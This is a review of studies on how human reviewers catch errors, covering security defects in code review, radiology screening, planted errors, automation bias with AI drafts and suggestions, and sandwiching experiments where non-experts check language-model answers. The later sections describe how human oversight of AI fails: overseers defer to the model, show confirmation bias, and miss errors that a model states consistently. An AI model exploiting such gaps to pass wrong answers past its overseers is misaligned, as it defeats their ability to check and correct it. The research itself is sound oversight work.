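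| Type of defect | Reviews that found it | Reviews that missed it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |
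| Poor checking that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers are better at finding defects that are visible in a few lines. For example, the C function strcpy copies text without checking that it fits in the space available, and a reviewer who knows this only has to see the function's name. But a line that uses a piece of memory can look normal even though another part of the program has already released that memory, so the reviewer has to follow the memory through the program to find the defect. Reviewers also tended to miss defects that show up only when the program runs, such as a failure to reject invalid input.

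Many of the missed defects are omissions, such as a missing check on who may open a file. Yet reviewers usually noticed when code failed to release a resource, which is also an omission. The likely reason is that a line that opens a file reminds reviewers to look for one that closes it, while nothing in the code reminds them of a permission check that the author never thought of.

Race conditions don't fit the pattern so well. They occur when the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and understanding them can require a lot of context. Even so, they make up a large share of the defects that reviewers find. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023), they account for 39% of the 539 security defects that reviewers pointed out in four other open-source projects. Paul and colleagues suggest that Chromium OS developers are good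 at programming simultaneous operations.

Another possibility is that race conditions look easier to catch than they are because of how the study collected its data. Let c be the true catch rate for a type of defect, a the chance that the keyword search finds a caught defect, and b the chance that a missed defect later appears among the project's fixed defects. The share found in the data is then:

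ca / (ca + (1−c)b)

Suppose reviewers catch half of all race conditions, the search finds 80% of those, and developers later report only 10% of the missed ones. The apparent catch rate would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, even though the true rate is 50%. Race conditions are often hard to reproduce, so many of the missed ones may never be reported. Similarly, the 516 successes and 374 failures don't mean that reviewers catch 58% of security defects, because both numbers depend on how Paul and colleagues searched and on which defects were discovered.

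The counting may also exaggerate how much more often reviewers catch defects that are visible in a few lines. The 239 missed defects produced 374 missed reviews because some came from several changes, so a defect spread over three changes could count as three failures. This makes the exact percentages less certain, although it doesn't explain why reviewers found all 53 dangerous functions but only 3 of 65 uses of a released resource.

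Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change affected more directories. The odds of finding one were about 4.5 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more careful. Reviewers also did better when they took longer, had often reviewed the same file, or had often exchanged reviews with the author. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

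Reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or had less time for each review, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to find security defects. These reviewers may also have received harder changes. The result doesn't show that knowing less helps, especially since familiarity with the file was an advantage.

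### Most comments are about maintenance

Code reviewers rarely discuss security defects. Yu and colleagues found 614 security comments among 432,585 review comments, or about one in 700, although their keyword search may have missed some. Most review comments don't address whether the program works.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the findings were maintainability defects (which they call evolvability defects), which make code harder to understand or change, such as an unhelpful variable name. Functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, made up about 20% of the professionals' findings and 13% of the students'. The remaining findings were false alarms.

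Later studies found similar proportions. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classifies more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects and reports that 75% concerned maintainability and 25% functionality. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) found a split of 74% to 26% among 417 concerns from seven projects.

These ratios count only the defects reviewers found, so they depend partly on which defects were present. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had already tested their code, so they had probably removed many functional defects before the review. A ratio of 75 to 25 would be consistent with reviewers catching nearly all the remaining functional defects or very few of them. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, but that figure combines different types of defects.

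Gunawardena and colleagues cite research at Microsoft suggesting that code reviewers tend to miss complex problems because of nitpicks. This resembles satisfaction of search in radiology, where finding one abnormality makes a radiologist more likely to miss another. A review with many correct comments may look thorough even if it misses the defect that makes the program fail.

### When the reviewer knows less

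Most reviewers in these archives have at least as much expertise as the author. A less expert reviewer who sees the same material will probably miss the errors they miss, but won't necessarily catch the errors they catch. The archives are therefore better evidence of what less expert reviewers miss than of what they find, except where those reviewers have different information or more time.

Waite and colleagues describe a study in which junior trainees found high-contrast abnormalities on CT scans about as well as experienced radiologists did, but were worse at finding low-contrast ones, which are harder to see. Teaching people to look more thoroughly may not replace expertise. In another study, students taught to inspect X-rays in a fixed order covered more of each image than untrained students, but interpreted them no better. Radiologists' skill is also narrow, since they were no better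 than laypeople at finding Waldo in the *Where's Waldo* picture books.

Less qualified readers can still catch cancers that experts miss. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch screening in which pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, read mammograms in addition to two radiologists. The radiographers flagged 713 mammograms that the radiologists had passed. The radiologists reviewed these and referred 122 of the women for further tests, 36 of whom had cancer. The radiologists had found 528 cancers on their own, so the radiographers' flags raised the total by about 7%.

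The study also estimates that if two radiographers had replaced the second radiologist and every woman they flagged had been referred, the screening would have caught 75% of cancers, compared with 73% under the actual arrangement. That difference could be due to chance. The main drawback would have been more false alarms, since only 28% of the referred women would have had cancer, compared with 36%. Radiographers work with mammograms every day, so a typical layperson would almost certainly do worse.

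Mäntylä and Lassenius's study allows a similar comparison for code. The students found more low-level problems, such as unnecessary variables, while the professionals more often noticed that a piece of code belonged elsewhere or that a feature was incomplete. However, the students' grades depended partly on how many defects they reported. They also reviewed much smaller programs in a different language, so some of the difference probably comes from the programs rather than the reviewers.

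Gunawardena and colleagues judged that finding 18% of the 417 concerns required no programming expertise, such as a line that was too long, and that another 25% would require only some training, such as a missing function description. All 59 concerns about the program's logic required programming expertise. Automated tools could also find 154 of the 177 concerns that they considered suitable for non-programmers, which leaves 23 concerns, or 5.5% of the total, that a non-programmer could find and a tool couldn't. These are the researchers' judgements, and they didn't test any non-programmers.

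Weaker reviewers can do better when they know something the author doesn't. Onder and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman whose chest scan a radiologist interpreted as showing the remains of a tumour and damage from radiotherapy. The doctor who requested the scan replied that the patient had never had cancer or radiotherapy, but had been heavily exposed to smoke from burning fuel. The radiologist looked again and corrected the diagnosis. The doctor could catch this error without being better at reading scans, because it contradicted the patient's history. But in a study that Brady lists, giving five experienced radiologists the patients' clinical details raised their average accuracy only from 77% to 80%.

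Weaker reviewers may also have trouble getting an error corrected. In another of Onder and colleagues' cases, a radiologist thought that a 10-year-old girl had torn an airway in a car accident. A doctor told him that inserting her breathing tube had been difficult and asked whether a blocked airway could explain her collapsed lung. The radiologist rejected the idea and searched for unusual cases that supported his diagnosis, an example of confirmation bias. By the second day the lung had largely recovered, and the doctor's explanation proved right.

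In code review, it helps if the reviewer can say how to fix the problem. In the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, code authors fixed 81% of security defects when the reviewer proposed a specific solution, but only 60% when the reviewer just pointed out the problem. Defects with an obvious solution may be easier to fix, so the suggestion may not account for the whole difference.

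## Planted errors and trained reviewers

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are to find, so they can calculate the catch rate that hospital and code archives usually can't provide. They can also give every reviewer the same material and change one thing at a time, such as the instructions. (Developers also plant bugs to train critics, which are models that list the faults in another model's output.)

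Planted errors can also help researchers learn why reviewers miss them. Some reviewers don't know enough to recognize the error, while others do but aren't looking for it. If researchers tell those who missed an error that there is one, anyone who then finds it must already have had the knowledge. Those who still can't find it may lack the knowledge or may be searching in the wrong place. The difference matters because better instructions can direct a weaker reviewer's attention but can't easily supply expertise.

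### Two flaws with the same cause

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. They randomly gave each person one of two versions, both of which failed to check what users typed in. One version allowed SQL injection because it pasted the user's text straight into a database command. Someone who typed part of a command instead of an employee number could make the database return the wrong records. The other accepted any whole number as an amount, so an employee could gain by entering a negative one.

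Participants didn't know at first that the study was about security. After they had reviewed the code once, the researchers told them that it contained a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
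| Negative amounts accepted | 66 | 21% | 11% | 68% |

After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, so nearly half of those misses came from not looking for security problems. One participant said they had been checking for good programming practice the first time. Only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the negative amounts found that problem after the warning.

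Many developers missed this flaw, even though a layperson can understand why a negative amount is a problem. In explaining why, they mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience six times. More often they said that they hadn't paid enough attention (ten mentions) or had focused on something else (nine). Another eight had mistaken an unrelated bug, which the researchers had planted as a control, for the vulnerability. SQL injection has a well-known, recognisable pattern, whereas nothing in the code prompts a reviewer to imagine a negative number. Most of those who did think of it said that they habitually check user input. Reviewers of Chromium OS had the same weakness, catching only 11% of the input-checking defects that Paul and colleagues identified.

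The second review also gave people more time and came after a questionnaire about security, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement. Extra time alone probably did little, since about half the participants had missed the control bug in the first review and none of them reported it in the second. But people looking for a vulnerability may have noticed an ordinary bug and not reported it.

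### Asking for a security review

A second experiment tested instructions more directly by randomly assigning them before the review began. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of code that registers website users. The code contained two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly.

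One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of those also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant. Both covered the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling method |
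|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking for a security review raised the catch rate for the two flaws together from 12% to 54%, making it about four and a half times as high. The odds of finding a flaw, which are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, rose about eightfold.

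Unlike the warning in the 2021 experiment, this request didn't reveal that there was anything to find, so anyone could use it in real work. But whoever writes the request has to know what kind of error to worry about, and developers rarely think of security unprompted. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, and only nine mentioned security among the issues they look for in reviews. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

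Even with the request, about half the reviewers missed the password in the log. Those given the request but no checklist most often explained that they had overlooked it. Reviewers who missed the weak scrambling method, MD5, mostly said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist can remind reviewers to consider whether a method is secure, but they still have to know or find out the answer. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 a good choice, while three said the checklist led them to look for more information.

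The checklists made no significant difference overall, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten or even twenty percentage points. Braz and colleagues counted only the planted flaws that people found, so we can't tell whether the request produced more false alarms. Some of the improvement may have come from people being readier to flag anything that looked suspicious.

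In the Chromium OS archive, reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects, but they may have been given harder changes. The 2021 experiment fits this explanation. Everyone reviewed code of the same difficulty, and people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw. The evidence is weak, though, because the 2022 experiment showed no clear relationship in either direction.

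### Faulty drafts that physicians sent

Doctors increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

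Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. Two drafts contained false statements (a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination). The other two left out an urgent warning. One did not identify signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

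Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

Primary care physicians presumably know the signs of ketoacidosis, so most of these misses probably came from inattention. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group that knew some drafts were wrong. Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool, and 75% said its drafts were safe to use. Medical Economics lists automation bias, confirmation bias and workload among the possible causes of the misses, but the study didn't test them separately.

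*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, between a quarter and a third of the time in each case. This is surprising, because omissions should be harder to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal work, argues that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. A lawyer checking for a missing precedent may have to repeat the whole search, but the physicians only had to read the patient's message and consider what it called for. The draft about the child also gave them something to object to, its advice about stomach viruses.

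The study used only two errors of each kind, so it is weak evidence that people generally catch omissions as easily as false statements. AI reviewers do seem to find omissions harder to catch than false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught all but seven of the errors, and those seven were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also finds that AI judges are especially bad at noticing omissions in clinical notes, although it had no human reviewers for comparison.

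### Wrong suggestions about scans

A doctor checking a draft reply can compare it with their own answer only if they stop to think of one. A radiologist can form an opinion from the scan, which should make a wrong AI suggestion easier to reject. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the ratings came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

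| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with a reliable system would not have discovered that some of them were much worse at rejecting bad advice.

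The drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the figures of around 80% come from readings with correct advice, not from unaided readings. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. Radiologists given a wrong suggestion may also have chosen a different wrong rating, so an incorrect rating doesn't necessarily mean that they followed the suggestion.

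In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. These were real errors by a commercial product rather than planted ones, but the researchers chose the scans to include them.

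Without seeing the software's marks, the inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of the places it had wrongly marked. With the marks, this fell to 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Moderately experienced radiologists went from 60% to 47%, a change that could be due to chance. The very experienced group stayed at 63%.

The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. They benefited from being shown where to look but had trouble dismissing the false marks. Many of the rating changes may also have been small, since a radiologist who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still doubted there was an aneurysm.

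Experience protected radiologists more in this study than in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. One possible reason is that an expert can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot and seeing an ordinary blood vessel. Choosing an exact rating on a scale leaves more room for doubt. But the study had only three radiologists at each level, so the very experienced group may also have been unusually resistant.

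A later experiment supports the idea that the reviewer's training matters. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some trainees saw a sensible estimate and the others saw a wrong one. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was sensible, but in 45% when it was wrong. For senior trainees, the share barely changed, from 91% to 89%.

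Participants in this experiment were given the findings in writing, so they didn't have to spot anything in an image. The junior trainees must have had trouble working out what the findings meant, which makes these expertise errors. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so the senior trainees may have found them easy to reject. A subtler error might have misled the senior trainees too.

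### When the AI system misses something

An AI system can also mislead a reviewer by not flagging a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

These readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was normal. This bears on whether second readers copy approvals as well as call-backs, which the screening archives left open. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study made a similar assumption, trusting that the developers must have designed the software to miss very little.

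Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A less expert reviewer might therefore be misled just as easily by a confident colleague, although an AI system can give the same bad advice to far more people.

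General warnings about AI may not help much. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI literacy diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model. Those whose model gave deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave unaltered advice. The course clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every physician had taken it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also mentions research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. By comparison, the developers asked for a security review were told what kind of error to look for.

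### Noticing an error and acting on it

Most of these experiments count an error as caught only if the reviewer's final answer is right, which can hide cases where the reviewer noticed the error but let it through. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing an error separately from letting it through. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted any errors.

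If we count a low agreement rating as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct scores. At those rates, if one AI score in ten were wrong, about two-thirds of the flags would be false. The experts did better on larger errors, catching 29% of those off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also caught a larger share of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%). But only nine planted scores were too generous, so the difference may depend on which ones the researchers happened to choose.

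The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. But the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, so the right response to a bad AI score was often to keep their own. A physician reviewing a draft, by contrast, has to edit it to stop an error from reaching a patient. Scoring first may even have protected the experts from being swayed by the AI's errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

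Other studies provide some evidence of the more worrying kind of inaction, in which reviewers doubt an output but don't act on the doubt. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior trainees gave the wrong risk estimates a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sensible ones. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but their recommendations still got much worse. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up on anything the software marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. A few developers in the 2021 code experiment said they had noticed the SQL injection in their first review but hadn't felt sure enough to report it.

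Less expert reviewers have more reason to doubt themselves, so this gap between noticing an error and acting on it may be wider for them. If reviewers could record a doubt without having to prove it, they could catch some errors that would get through if they could only approve or reject, but they would also raise more false alarms.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Results depend heavily on which errors are chosen. Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that required outside knowledge to identify, so their 44% mostly measures how well people catch errors they could verify from the video. One video also contained an unplanted error that did require outside knowledge. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of meiosis (the division that produces eggs and sperm), when they actually copy it before meiosis begins. The AI system detected the error, but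 all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge.

An overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of SQL injections and 21% of missing checks for negative amounts, as in the first reviews in the study by Braz and colleagues. They would catch 56% of all flaws if four in five were SQL injections and the rest were missing checks, but only 30% if those proportions were reversed.

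Researchers often don't know the natural mix of error types. *One note in three* (2026), which examines the notes that AI tools write about medical appointments, cites an audit of five products in which omissions made up 76% of the errors. In the paper's own count, added or incorrect content made up 63%, leaving at most 37% for omissions. The two studies used different methods to find errors and examined different products, so the mix in any particular hospital could differ from both.

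Errors were also much more common in these experiments than they would be in most good products. They affected 22% of the drafts that the physicians checked, 30% of the test suggestions about mammograms, and half of the aneurysm scans and trainees' risk estimates. People can notice when a system is this unreliable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 student and qualified radiographers used a real AI system that was wrong about 9 of 21 X-ray examinations. Each saw only three examinations, yet their trust in the system fell by the end.

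Reviewers would have less reason to suspect a more reliable system, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made their physicians less vigilant, even though almost one draft in four contained an error. Catch rates in practice could therefore be lower than in the experiments. But no patient was at risk in the simulations, and doctors might check more carefully when someone could be harmed.

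Small samples add to the uncertainty. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the draft about the child with ketoacidosis. If the 20 were a random sample of primary care physicians, the true catch rate for that error could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Testing more physicians would narrow that range, but only for this error, and a different omission might be much easier or harder to notice.

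## Non-experts scored against expert answers

Planted errors may differ from the ones a model would make, so some experiments use a model's own answers instead. Experts decide which answers are right, non-experts judge the same answers, and researchers compare the two sets of verdicts. Most of the mistakes in these experiments are expertise errors, because the questions come from subjects such as medicine and law, in which the reviewers have no training.

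### Laypeople judging medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested people who had little besides the answer itself to judge it by. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group. About 300 people then took part in three experiments, each judging ten answers.

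In one experiment, participants tried to tell the doctors' answers from the model's and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing whether each came from a doctor or the model.

| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
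| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers "not valid", compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors' answers. They were a little more suspicious of the worse AI answers but at least as suspicious of the doctors' answers, possibly because they found the AI answers easier to understand.

For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The cautious wording makes the AI answer sound responsible, and a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to doubt it.

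However, a "low accuracy" answer wasn't necessarily wrong, since an answer fell into that group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Knowing the source also affected the physicians' ratings. When three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing who had written each one, they gave the AI answers significantly lower scores. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the AI answers that laypeople accepted may therefore have been acceptable, so 13% isn't a reliable measure of how often laypeople caught errors.

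### Sandwiching

Real users can also question a model, which might reveal errors that a single answer doesn't. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing methods like this with sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than the non-experts but does worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without any of the experts' help or writing, and the experts then score the results. If a method works well enough in these tests, people might be able to rely on it for questions that no expert can answer.

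Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in 2022. They used published answer keys instead of experts, and their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The model was a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories, with a time limit too short to read the story. All the questions had four options.

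| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best. To gain that much, they must have corrected nearly 30% of its errors, or more if they also rejected some of its right answers.

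Participants checked the model in several ways. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and specific facts before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, which could reveal inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it, which let them check that the quotation was real without reading all 5,000 words.

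Cross-examining a model exposes an error only if the model contradicts itself. One participant wanted to know which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The model rejected the laissez-faire style in one conversation and the authoritarian style in another, both times crediting a more democratic style. The participant chose the democratic style, but the right answer was authoritarian. Because the model repeated its mistake, asking again made the wrong answer look more reliable.

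Participants were also too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

The experiment's results included only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group who did too well without the model to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of checking worked. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't have that feedback.

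### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People who use a model can outscore it without being able to judge its answers. Suppose someone working alone scores 57% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest. They must know about 43% of the answers, because guessing on the other 57% adds about 14 points. If they instead copy the model on the questions they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, they score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75.5%. This is close to the 75% that people scored in the MMLU experiment.

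This calculation is only an illustration, because people have partial knowledge and the questions they can't answer may be harder for the model too. But the transcripts suggest something similar happened. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 399 of the MMLU answers that people gave with the model's help. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model.

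Conversations may run long because the questions are hard, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. Still, a participant who overrules the model on a question they can already answer isn't a weaker reviewer on that question. The strategy also stops helping as models improve, because a person's knowledge can't correct a model that already knows everything they know.

Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for QuALITY. The stories were fictional and participants had no time to read them, so they couldn't have known the answers in advance. The gain on that task is better evidence that non-experts can check a model's work, at least when they can search the source text.

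### Questions that participants couldn't answer

To reduce the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with harder two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language that few people know. The 192 participants each received four questions, three that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had got wrong. They averaged 55% on their own, barely better than guessing, and then discussed each question with the model.

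Participants who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of its original answers. Another group first read two arguments by a language model, one for each option. They scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's 75%.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail to estimate a catch rate. Across both groups, participants chose the right option in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies they failed to choose the right option in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. They were more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, but there were three times as many right answers, so false alarms outnumbered catches.

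Only 40 of those 72 catches, or 21% of the wrong answers, came from participants drawing contradictions out of the model, piecing together the right answer from what it told them, or both. A model that stuck consistently to a wrong answer would have been harder to catch this way. In another 20 cases, the model supported the correct option during the conversation, so participants could get the question right by believing it. In the remaining 12, they had apparently clicked the wrong option by mistake, consulted an outside source, already known the answer or learned nothing useful.

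### Twenty minutes of research

The pilot participants spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions.

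This setting is a form of open consultancy, in which the reviewer sees the answer one model chose and its argument for it. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a Lojban translation, for example, one suggestion was to check the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

Participants with the suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Participants could still have caught some errors. For example, someone who scored 74% and overturned four of the model's 12 wrong answers must also have overturned four or five of its 36 right ones. On average, participants lost at least one right answer for each error they caught.

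Participants' confidence in the model's wrong answers rose when they read its reasoning, and rose again after they did their own research. Their notes help explain this, as many treated the absence of contradictory evidence as support for the model. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues interpret the increase as confirmation bias, since participants expected the model to be right and may have counted support for part of its argument as support for its answer.

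People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds no problem with it. Suppose research turns up apparent counter-evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a search finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right should rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If it finds counter-evidence, they should fall to a quarter (0.1/0.4). The log odds should therefore change by about +0.41 or −1.39, which for wrong answers averages 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39, or about −0.31. With any informative search, people who weigh the evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but their log odds should fall on average across all the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also measured their participants' confidence in log odds, and found that it rose.

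That supports confirmation bias as the explanation, although the model was wrong on only 12 questions, and online material about those may have been unusually misleading. Some participants may also have started with too little confidence in the model. A stronger test would compare how people research the same 12 questions with and without first seeing the model's answer.

Between their first and last estimates, the reviewers raised the odds of the model's answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. They were picking up some real evidence of error, but often not enough to change their verdict. Accuracy doesn't capture this. A reviewer who ends up 95% sure of the right answers and 70% sure of the wrong ones has accepted every error, but someone could still use those probabilities to decide which answers to send to an expert.

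### What the null result leaves open

Recchia and colleagues warn that their results are only weak evidence about whether better methods could work. They tested simple forms of help on questions with two options, and GPT-4's suggestions weren't very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following poor suggestions leaves participants less time for better ones. The main study could reliably detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller one. Recchia and colleagues also expect that confirmation bias might be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate.

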